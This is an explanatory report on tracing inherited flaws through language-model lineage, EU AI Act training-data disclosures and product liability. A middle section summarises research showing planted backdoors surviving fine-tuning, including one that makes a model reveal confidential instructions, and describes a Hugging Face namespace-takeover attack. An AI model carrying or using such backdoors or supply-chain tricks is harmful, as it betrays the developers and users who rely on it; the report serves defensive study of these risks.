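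Knowing how a model was derived from its parent is also useful, because a quantized copy is likely to keep a flaw that fine-tuning might have removed. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* reports that more than half of the entries for licence and reuse method are empty. Its software predicts the reuse method from a model's configuration file and tags, which increased the number of chains with a known method at every step from 31,795 to 131,788. The software can't find undeclared parents, because it works from links that are already known.

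### A defect in Alder, three generations down

Suppose Alder's owner finds that the model leaks confidential instructions when a prompt contains a certain phrase. Alder has 1,000 children, 1,000 grandchildren and 1,000 great-grandchildren, and the owner wants to find all 3,000.

The owner can find a great-grandchild through the tree only if developers declared all three links between it and Alder. If they declare each link with probability p, independently of the others, the share found in generation k is pᵏ.

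| Links declared | Children found | Grandchildren found | Great-grandchildren found | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 729 | 2,439 (81%) |
| 80% | 800 | 640 | 512 | 1,952 (65%) |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 125 | 875 (29%) |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 27 | 417 (14%) |

Recovering missing links therefore increases the number of descendants found by a larger proportion than the number of known links. If half of the links were declared and the owner recovered 60% of the rest, 80% of the links would be known, and the number of descendants found would more than double.

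Long chains are common enough among language models to matter. Horwitz and colleagues found that more than 5% of language models were at least five steps from the original model, whereas 96% of vision models were one step away. If 80% of links were declared, the owner would find about a third of the models five steps down.

Real trees are also less even than this one. If the developer of the Granite child with the most descendants hadn't declared its parent, most of the later generations would have been missing from IBM's tree. A missing link to a quantized copy would usually hide only that copy. Alder's owner should therefore check popular fine-tunes by hand first. The owner could also compare each suspected descendant directly with Alder, using a statistical test like those researchers applied to Pangu, which wouldn't depend on the chain of declared links.

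A flaw in Heron, FormReader's vision encoder, would be harder to trace through the tree, because the field has no relation for a borrowed component. A flaw in Alibaba's encoder would also be hard to trace to KETI's derivative of HyperCLOVA X, because the tree leads from the derivative back to Naver's model, whose card doesn't name the encoder. A search for exact copies of Heron's weights would find FormReader, but only if FormReader's weights were public. Products with private weights, such as Cursor's Composer 2, don't appear in the tree.

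The number of models found is also a poor measure of how many users the owner can protect. In the sample that Longpre, Akiki and colleagues studied, fewer than 3,000 models accounted for about half of all downloads, so warning the developers of a few popular descendants could protect more users than finding hundreds of obscure ones. Alder's own downloads may understate the scale of the problem. Horwitz and colleagues found that for half of the models with children, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself.

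### Evidence that defects survive further training

A descendant model doesn't necessarily inherit its ancestor's flaw. Researchers have studied this by planting backdoors that respond to a particular trigger, so they know what to look for after further training.

Vision encoders are an obvious place to look for inherited flaws, since many products share a few of them. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, altered only the encoder and then tested assistants built on it. When an image contained the trigger, more than 99% of the time the assistants described something else that the researchers had chosen. Existing detection methods did not reliably find the backdoor. Liu and Zhang note that developers often freeze an encoder to preserve its performance, as the developers of LLaVA did, and freezing also preserves its flaws.

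Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor from a language model either. In *Malice in Agentland* (2025), the backdoor persisted after researchers fine-tuned compromised models on clean data, using up to 5,000 examples in one setting. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors in models that write software could survive fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, and that an attacker could make them more persistent before releasing the model. Congress's question to Cursor about backdoor checks on Kimi K2.5 was therefore reasonable.

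A flaw can also survive in a weaker form. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its confidential instructions. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted articles with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for one fine-tuned from a clean base, so a developer who checked only its performance on the task would have noticed nothing wrong.

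These experiments show that flaws can pass to descendants, but they don't measure how often released models contain backdoors. Accidental flaws may behave differently because nobody designed them to last. Still, some of SigLIP2's blind spots also survived further training in Qwen3-VL. Alder's owner should therefore send developers a test with the warning, so they can check whether their own models still have the flaw.

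### When a name leads to a different model

Even a correctly declared link can lead to the wrong model. Software usually downloads a model from Hugging Face by the author's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an author's account was deleted, anyone could register its name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the same author and model names, and software that used those names would download the replacement.

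They tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two large cloud services that still offered models whose authors had deleted their accounts. For each service, Saraf and Balassiano registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own computer. When they deployed the model through the service, the code gave them access to the environment running it. In Google's case, the environment was a container with limited access to the rest of the cloud. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment.

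Transferring a model to a new owner can hide the same danger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so software that uses the old name keeps working and nobody has a reason to change it. If the old owner then deletes the account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the software downloads the attacker's model. Saraf and Balassiano found thousands of open-source projects containing names that could be taken over, either in this way or after a simple deletion.

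The `base_model` field also identifies a parent by name. If that name changed hands, a tester who followed the link to compare FormReader with its base could download a model that FormReader's developer had never used. Recording the exact version, with a checksum of its files, would prevent this. The checksum would also help Alder's owner if the flaw affected only version 2.1.

### Who receives the warning

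People who find a flaw often don't know whom to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Most asked for little more than the model's name, although developers said they also needed the version and the product or service the person had used it through. The paper found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

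Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, with six required fields and up to 30 in total. The person reporting selects the affected model, and the software suggests developers, security agencies and databases to notify. It then sends one report to all the recipients the person chooses. This is particularly useful for a trick that works on chatbots from several companies. It is less useful for an inherited flaw, because a report about Alder would go to Alder's developer but not automatically to the developers of its descendants. The researchers leave the problem of flaws that spread through fine-tuning for future work.

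*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that disclosure centres let organisations subscribe to tags. Meta could subscribe to "Llama 3.3", for example, and a government agency to reports about cybersecurity. Developers of descendants could use the same system. FormReader's developer could subscribe to "Alder" and "Heron" and receive warnings about both without publicly revealing that it used them.

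| Way to send a warning | Who needs to know the lineage | Who may not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| The person reporting chooses recipients, as in FLARE-AI | The person reporting | Developers of descendants that the person doesn't know about |
| Developers subscribe to the models they used | Each developer | Developers who don't subscribe, or who don't know their source's own ancestors |
| The owner follows the tree on Hugging Face | The public | Developers with undeclared links or private models |

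Subscriptions seem most promising for companies that want to keep their sources private, but they don't help customers who don't know what a product contains. The tree would help FormReader's customers more, but only if FormReader's developer had declared the encoder.

Warning everyone at once can also be dangerous. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues point out that a central collection of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, and their system stores no reports by default. An owner who writes to thousands of developers should assume the message will become public. Publicity hardly matters if the flaw is that Heron misreads crowded tables, but details of a working backdoor could help attackers. In that case, the owner could warn the developers of the most popular descendants and give them time to respond before telling everyone else.

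Alder's owner can't repair the descendants by releasing a corrected model. Hugging Face's `new_version` field makes the old model's page link to its replacement, but FormReader contains its own altered copy of Alder's weights, which the new release doesn't change. FormReader's developer would have to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected Alder, or try to train the flaw out of FormReader, and then test the result. Adapters are easier to update because a developer can pair an existing adapter with the corrected Alder, but the adapter was trained with the old weights, so it needs testing too.

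## The European Union's question about model dependencies and how labs answered it

In the European Union, leaving out a base model can now lead to a fine, whereas a developer on Hugging Face can leave the `base_model` field empty without penalty. The EU's AI Act requires each provider, meaning the company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the market under its own name, to publish a summary of the content it used for training. Providers must follow a European Commission template, which includes a field called "Model dependencies".

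The rule has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but nobody could enforce it for the first year. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises compliance. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish.

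### Two documents for different readers

The European Commission designed the public summary of training content mainly to help copyright holders enforce their rights. Its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) also lists benefits for privacy, research and competition. Under competition, it mentions that users and companies may want to know whether a provider distilled one model from another. The stated aims do not include tracing flaws or safety properties from model to model.

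A fuller document, the *Model Documentation Form*, is part of a code of practice that providers can sign to show they meet the Act's other documentation duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the template is mandatory and the code is voluntary.

Providers don't have to publish the form. Under the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces, the AI Office requests only the items it needs, national authorities make their requests through the AI Office, and both must keep the answers confidential. Providers share some items without being asked with "downstream providers", the companies that build products on their models. These companies can ask for more if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act, and should normally get an answer within 14 days. Most open-source models are exempt from the form, but not from the public summary.

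| Subject | Public summary | Documentation form | Who sees the form's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | General-purpose models "already placed on the Union market" that the provider modified or fine-tuned, with links to their summaries | General-purpose models "previously placed on the market" that the provider modified or fine-tuned; otherwise "N/A" | AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies |
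| Use of synthetic data | Yes or no, and the type (text, images and so on) | A tick box | AI Office, national authorities, downstream companies |
| Models that generated it | Names of general-purpose models on the market; "information" about any others | Models and methods, as part of a description of about 300 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Training process | Not required | Main stages, in about 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
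| Proof of identity | Not required | A checksum of the files or the address of the service, where available | AI Office, national authorities |

Only one of the two dependency questions mentions the EU, but they probably have the same scope, because the Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it in the EU. The form also calls for "N/A" when a model has no such dependency, which may explain why DeepSeek used that answer for V4.

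The sample answer for the training process begins with a model "initialized with randomly selected weights". The disputes over Naver's encoder and Huawei's Pangu are about whether those models started that way. Regulators can obtain this information, along with the teacher models' names and the checksum, but a company building on the model doesn't receive any of it automatically. The names and checksum would help that company trace an inherited flaw.

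### Which models count as general-purpose

Both dependency questions cover only general-purpose models, so the answers depend on how the EU defines them. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and developers can build it into many products. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives large generative models as the typical example. A model that handles only one medium, such as text, audio, images or video, can qualify if it is flexible enough, and so can a model fine-tuned to excel at a particular task.

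In July 2025, the Commission issued guidelines that added a rule of thumb that a model is probably general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) cites an exception in the guidelines for a model that only transcribes speech, which is not general-purpose even if it meets both conditions, because its range of tasks is too narrow.

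### What the labs filed

Most large developers published nothing until enforcement was close. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summaries as of March 2026, according to *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press.

Providers are supposed to publish the summary by the day a model goes on sale in the EU. GPT-5.2 went on sale there on 11 December 2025, but version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July 2026, three months after that model's release. OpenAI completed its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) on 2 September, after the AI Office had gained the power to impose fines and a day before the model went on sale.

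Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) for Gemma 4, an open-weight model released in April, also came out at the end of July. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is dated the day of the model's release. NVIDIA published one summary for a vision model and another for the whole Nemotron 3 and 3.5 family.

| Provider and model | Answer on model dependencies | Models named as sources of synthetic data | Other models used |
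|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5.2 | "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" | GPT-5, o-series and GPT-4 family | Specialised models, both OpenAI's and other companies', without names |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Same as GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Same as GPT-5.2 |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Same as GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 | Same as GPT-5.2 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | "Not applicable" | None, only types: speech-to-text, language and vision-language models | Anthropic models not on the market, without names |
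| Google, Gemma 4 | "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model" | The "Gemini 3 family" | Possibly fine-tuned internal models and models that are not general-purpose |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron Nano 12B v2 VL | Developed from Nemotron Nano 12B v2 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 and five Qwen models | Blank |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Nano, Super and Ultra | Not fine-tunes or modifications of a "previously placed" general-purpose model | More than 60, in one list for the whole family | Eleven internal teachers, with names |
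| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | Developed from Nemotron 3 Nano | Same family list | Same eleven |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Developed from Nemotron 3 Nano | Same family list | Same eleven |

Anthropic's answer of "Not applicable", taken at face value, means that it did not fine-tune Claude Opus 4.8 to make Opus 5. In the system card, Anthropic called Opus 5 an upgrade to Opus 4.8 without explaining whether it had trained the older model further. If it had, the template would have required Anthropic to name Opus 4.8, which was already on the market. The two models could still share an earlier, unreleased base.

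The denials from OpenAI and Google are broader than the question, because "a prior model" could include one that was never on the market. NVIDIA's wording follows the question closely and rules out only earlier models that were on the market. Even under the broader wording, a lab might consider an unreleased pretrained model to be an early stage of the finished product rather than a "prior model".

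OpenAI adds that its training data disclosures also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but it doesn't list those releases, so a customer using a later version can't be sure which summary covers it.

### Who names the teachers

NVIDIA gives the most useful answers about synthetic data, naming exact models such as Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3.2. It also names its eleven internal teachers, such as "Teacher-Competitive-Coding" and "Teacher-Agentic-Safety", and explains that they all drew on different mixtures of the training data described in the summary. DeepSeek left its similar specialists out of V4's model card. However, NVIDIA doesn't disclose which weights its teachers started from, and its single list for the Nemotron family doesn't show which outside model taught which Nemotron.

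OpenAI names specific models, all its own, but each list uses the word "including", so it may be incomplete. Google's "Gemini 3 family" covers several models that may have different faults. Anthropic gives only types of models. The template would require it to name any general-purpose language model on the market that it had used, but not a speech-to-text model that only transcribes.

NVIDIA's list is also incomplete, omitting Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5.5, which both appear in the model card for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Claude's omission is consistent with the template, which excludes models that a provider used only to clean data. GPT-5.5 generated a dataset, so its omission is harder to explain, unless the dataset was public and belonged in another section.

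The EU summary also omits the reward model that graded Nemotron 3 Nano's answers. The Commission's instructions for the synthetic-data section mention AI feedback during reinforcement learning, so the reward model probably belonged in that section. The model card and technical report are still better sources on Nemotron's teacher models than the legally required summary.

The Commission intended readers to follow links from each model to the summaries of the models it depends on. NVIDIA's list of teacher models has no such links, and often no summary exists to link to. Developers of older models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 have until August 2027 to publish theirs.

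### What a correct answer can leave out

A provider can complete the template correctly and still leave out much of a model's lineage. Suppose a lab pretrains a base model, never releases it, and builds two products from it. Neither product modifies a model on the market, so the lab can truthfully report no dependencies for either. If a researcher finds a backdoor in one, people relying on the public summaries would not know to check the other.

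This gap does little harm to copyright holders. A provider that modifies a model already on the market may describe only the data it added, because the original model should have its own summary. A provider that starts from an unreleased model must describe all the training data. The Commission's wording therefore works for tracing books and photographs, but it doesn't help trace flaws.

Encoders fall outside the question for a different reason. A vision encoder usually generates no language, so it is unlikely to count as a general-purpose model. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni contains a vision encoder and an audio encoder, but NVIDIA names only the language model under "Model dependencies". The audio encoder, Parakeet, comes from a speech-transcription model, the kind of model the Commission excluded in its example. NVIDIA's summary for the 12B vision model also omits the encoder, although the model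 card names it.

The wording is less clear when an encoder was part of a general-purpose model. Naver took its vision encoder from Qwen2.5-VL, which can answer questions about images and is probably a general-purpose model. But the Commission asks about models that are "the result of a modification" of another, and it isn't obvious that removing one part and attaching it to a different language model counts as a modification. A sentence of guidance on components would settle this.

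The dependency question also excludes distillation, but the Commission covers some of it in the section on synthetic data. GPT-6 Astra's documentation therefore declares no dependencies but names three teacher models on another page.

The section on synthetic data has exceptions of its own:

- **Enrichment.** Providers don't have to report models that they used to add information to existing data, and the Commission's examples include writing descriptions of images. But a vision model trained on another model's descriptions can learn that model's mistakes. If Quill had described photographs of invoices instead of answering questions about them, FormReader's company might not have had to name it.
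- **Public datasets.** A provider reports a public collection of AI-written answers with its other public data, and must name it only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of that type. Suppose a provider uses 10 trillion tokens of public text, so that the threshold is 300 billion. A collection of one million DeepSeek-R1 solutions, each 5,000 tokens long, contains 5 billion. The provider could cover it with a general description and never mention DeepSeek.
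- **Web pages.** Chatbot answers that a crawler happened to collect were not "created by or on behalf of the provider", so they count as scraped data.

The template also doesn't require developers to state how much data came from each teacher. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticises the Commission more generally for accepting broad ranges instead of exact figures on the size and composition of datasets. The Commission says it limited the detail to protect trade secrets. That is a fair reason not to publish an exact recipe, but a weaker reason to withhold a teacher's name, since the Commission already requires names when the teacher is a general-purpose model on the market.

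Two of these gaps are more serious together. Cloud and colleagues found that hidden traits passed from teacher to student mainly when both models had the same base. OpenAI discloses that it trained GPT-6 Astra on GPT-5.6's outputs, so a tester would want to know whether the two share a pretrained base. OpenAI's statement about "a prior model" suggests that they don't, but a provider that answered only the Commission's question would not have to say whether the teacher and student share a base.

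### How the AI Accountability Lab grades the summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin collects and grades the summaries. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the lab's method, which divides each summary into eight parts and applies 242 measures in all. Scores for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency grade, and those for accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness grade, which reflects whether people can act on the information.

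The number of summaries rose quickly as enforcement approached. An exhaustive search by Blankvoort and colleagues had found only five by 12 January 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), published on 7 August, counted 39. By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab had graded. It also listed 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but for which it had found none.

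The missing list includes 14 Google models, among them Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini Robotics ER 2. Google might argue that its family summaries cover some of these. The Commission allows one summary for several models, but only if the content would be identical for each. Otherwise, a provider must publish a short summary of the data it added and link to the original. Google trained Gemini 3.7 Flash on some data as recent as March 2026, so that model probably needs at least its own short summary. The lab that compiled the list calls it preliminary and may have failed to find some documents. It found several only by accident or after following a series of links.

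The highest grades went mostly to small companies and public projects.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| NVIDIA, Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Google, Gemma 4 | C+ | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
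| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | D | F |

These grades are a poor guide to lineage. Only 28 of the 242 measures cover synthetic data and miscellaneous sources, which the lab scores together. Model dependencies come under general information, alongside details such as the provider's address. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) wrote "N/A" under dependencies for Apertus 1.5, much like Anthropic's answer for Opus 5, but the institute's summary received far better grades.

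AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the summary 56.45% for transparency overall, but gives the part on synthetic and other data 26% for clarity and 31% for completeness. The lab notes that Anthropic did not list the models it used. The same part scores 100% for correctness, though an answer as general as "large language models" is hard to get wrong, and an outsider couldn't check a more specific one without Anthropic's records.

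The lab has found Microsoft's summary for MAI-DS-R1 but was still evaluating it in early December. The grade would be especially useful because Microsoft made the model by training DeepSeek-R1 further, so the summary should contain a clear example of a declared dependency on another company's model.

In August, the lab accused most providers of trying to "box-tick their way out of actual compliance obligations". OpenAI's disclosure supports that criticism, because it describes websites in general terms where the template requires a list of domain names. Some providers evidently disagree about how much detail they must provide. The lab refers readers to a Euractiv article, "AI labs at odds with EU over half-hearted data disclosures", which includes responses from providers and the AI Office.

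### The AI Office's inquiry

Only the AI Office can decide whether an incomplete summary breaks the law. It can check whether a provider filled in the template properly and demand corrections, but the Commission has ruled out checking whether a provider used particular works. The office could compare a provider's public answer about dependencies with the description of training in the confidential form. If it doubted both, its power to evaluate models might let it test the weights, which outsiders can't do for a closed model.

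The office has begun to use its powers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that the office had been very cooperative until then but now expected companies to have their documentation ready. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name the companies. According to the AI Accountability Lab, the office is also investigating whether providers have complied with the rules on public summaries.

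Mätzler adds that the office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream companies. When Fynn found Kimi's name in Cursor's traffic in March, social media was the only place to report it. Someone who made a similar discovery today could report it to an authority that can impose a fine, provided the law treats the modified model as a new one with its own provider.

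## Liability for a modified model under European Union law

Suppose the company behind FormReader, the imaginary assistant built from Alder, also sells a phone app called FormReader Home. The app reads photographed medicine labels and reminds people when to take each dose. Nobody has noticed that Alder occasionally drops the zero and the decimal point when it copies small quantities, so "0.5 mg" becomes "5 mg". Fine-tuning didn't remove this defect. In January 2027, a customer in Munich follows a reminder, takes ten times the prescribed dose and spends a week in hospital.

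In the EU, the AI Act determines who has to document a modified model, and the new Product Liability Directive determines who has to compensate an injured customer. The two laws use different tests, so a company that modifies a model can be liable for an injury the model causes even if the company was not required to document it.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it, but doesn't define when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) took the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Its rule of thumb compares training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier becomes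 a provider if

compute for the modification / compute for the original model > 1/3

FormReader's company is far below this threshold. The guidelines include a common estimate of a language model's training compute, which is six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Alder has 8 billion weights. If its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, a third of which is 2.4 × 10²³. FormReader's 400,000 training answers, at 500 tokens each, come to 200 million tokens, or about 9.6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The company would have had to do 25,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

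Composer 2 is well over it. Cursor's account was that about a quarter of the total compute came from Kimi K2.5 and the rest from Cursor, which gives

0.75 / 0.25 = 3

This is nine times the threshold. A modifier stays within the one-third limit only if the original model accounts for at least three quarters of the total compute, so Cursor's figure could be badly wrong without changing the result. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the weights, and it isn't obvious that the model's repeated attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning count. But Cursor's own compute would have to shrink ninefold to reach the threshold.

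In 2025, the Commission expected few modifications to pass the test. Composer 2 apparently passed it eight months later. If Composer 2 counts as a general-purpose model, which is likely because its base is one, Cursor became its provider in the EU and should have named Kimi K2.5 in a public summary.

A modifier's duties cover only the modification. Cursor would have to document its own training and data, but not Moonshot's. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and assess the risks of the new model. Limiting documentation to the modification is sensible, because a modifier can rarely reconstruct another company's training run, but the resulting documents do little to expose inherited defects. Even if FormReader's company had crossed the threshold, it would have had to describe its 400,000 answers but not Alder's trouble with decimals.

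### When the original's compute is secret

Many developers don't publish their training compute. If a modifier can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the European Commission replaces the threshold with a fixed one:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original model has systemic risk, which is a third of the level at which the AI Act presumes a model to be among the most capable
- 3.3 × 10²² operations otherwise, which is a third of the level at which the Commission presumes a model to be general-purpose

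The fallback in effect treats the original as the smallest model that would normally belong to its class, so withholding the original's training compute usually lowers the threshold. Alder's actual threshold is 2.4 × 10²³ operations. If nobody could estimate Alder's training compute, the fallback would be about seven times lower. A company that used 10²³ operations for continued pretraining would then become a provider, which it would not have if Alder's developer had published the training compute.

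The fallback also requires the modifier to know whether the original model has systemic risk, because that determines which of two thresholds applies, and one is 100 times the other. Kimi K2.5 uses 32 billion weights for each token. By the Commission's estimate, Cursor would have reached the lower threshold after about 174 billion tokens and the higher one after about 17 trillion.

All of these comparisons require the base model's name, which Cursor left out at launch. Hiding the base doesn't reduce a company's duties, because a company that appears to have built the whole model has to document all of it. A company that makes only small changes to a model therefore has a reason to name its base. FormReader's company can show that it isn't a provider only by telling the AI Office about Alder, but it doesn't have to tell its customers.

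### Who pays for the injury

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful. It explicitly counts software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, as a product.

FormReader's company is liable as the manufacturer of the app. Article 8 also makes it liable for a defective component that it chose to build in, so it can't avoid liability by proving that the error came from Alder. Alder's developer may also be liable as the component's manufacturer. If both are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either company, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law.

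The table shows how the answer changes with the source of the defect.

| Where the defect began | FormReader's company | The other developer |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, supplied as part of a business | Liable | Alder's developer is liable too |
| Alder, released as free open-source software outside any business | Liable | Alder's developer is exempt |
| The company's own fine-tuning | Liable | Alder's developer is exempt if it proves that the defect was probably absent when it released Alder |
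| Wrong answers from Quill, the teacher model | Liable | Quill's developer is probably not liable |

The last row is an interpretation that no court has tested. The directive covers components built into a product, and FormReader contains none of Quill's weights. It was trained on Quill's answers, but these are text, and the directive doesn't treat information as a product. If this interpretation is right, a developer who copies weights shares liability with whoever made them, while a developer who distils a model is solely liable.

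The open-source exemption clearly protects a university group that gives its model away, but it is harder to apply to a company that releases free weights to attract customers to a paid service. The directive treats software as commercial if it is supplied for a price or in exchange for most uses of personal data, but free products can also be commercial. Writing as a small software developer, Januschewsky (2026) suspects in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the business context matters more than the price. The directive also defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, and courts may have to decide whether published weights meet that definition.

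Alder's licence may disclaim all liability. The disclaimer can't defeat the customer's claim, because Article 15 overrides such terms, but it may limit what FormReader's company can recover from Alder's developer. The directive specifically lets a small software maker agree with a business customer that it won't have to reimburse that business. Germany left this rule out of its draft law because it thought existing contract law already covered the point, according to *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025).

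### Why compute doesn't settle liability

Under the Product Liability Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then sells it, becomes liable as a manufacturer. Where product safety law sets no other threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and if it also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the level of risk.

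Fine-tuning with far less than one third of the original compute could meet both conditions if it destroyed a model's refusals. A much longer training run might not meet them if it left the model no more dangerous. The European Commission states that its guidelines are not legally binding and apply only to the AI Act, so a court deciding on the Munich injury does not need to consider compute.

A modifier can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part the modification didn't affect. FormReader's company probably can't use this exemption, even though Alder was faulty from the start. The company sells its own product with Alder inside, which makes it an ordinary manufacturer responsible for the product's components.

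The exemption would help other businesses more, such as one that adapts a finished assistant for a client. That business would need to know exactly what it had changed, which is easy to show for an adapter but hard after full fine-tuning, which may affect every part of the model.

### What the customer has to prove

The customer must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Hospital costs and lost income count as damage. The customer can prove the defect with a photograph of the label and a copy of the reminder. A court must presume that a product is defective if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle, and a reminder for ten times the dose on the label seems comparable. The court must also presume the causal link if the defect typically causes that kind of damage, as a tenfold dose typically causes an overdose.

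Many AI failures will be less obvious. If the defect or the causal link is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, the customer only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The customer can establish that difficulty without explaining how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

None of this requires the customer to have heard of Alder. But if FormReader's company goes bankrupt and the customer has to claim compensation from Alder's developer instead, the customer must find out which model the app contains and show that the model was defective.

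Once a customer has presented a plausible claim, Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. This can include documents the defendant has to compile for the case, such as a list of the app's models and their versions. If the defendant doesn't disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. A lawsuit could therefore produce the full statement that the company never published.

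But the order covers only evidence that the defendant has. Alder's test records belong to its developer, and the directive leaves it to national law whether third parties must disclose evidence. The customer might have to sue Alder's developer to see those records.

Alder's developer could argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the developer knew. FormReader's company could try the same defence, but if a researcher had already published the decimal error, not having read the paper would be no excuse. Freeman and colleagues report that Germany's draft keeps this defence and Finland's excludes it.

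An undisclosed base model also affects the time limits for suing. The customer has three years to sue, starting when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the identity of the company responsible. If the customer was never told that the app uses Alder, the period for suing Alder's developer may not have begun. But the right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if Alder is still undisclosed. For injuries that emerge slowly, the limit is 25 years.

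### Losses the directive doesn't cover

If the original FormReader misread an invoice and a shop overpaid a supplier, the shop could not recover the money under the directive, which covers death and injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of private data. The shop would have to rely on its contract or on other national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

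The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose models cover documentation, risk and fines, not compensation for losses such as those a shop suffers when a model misreads an invoice.

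### Start dates and national laws

The Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, which left products launched that day under neither the old law nor the new one. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* corrected the date.

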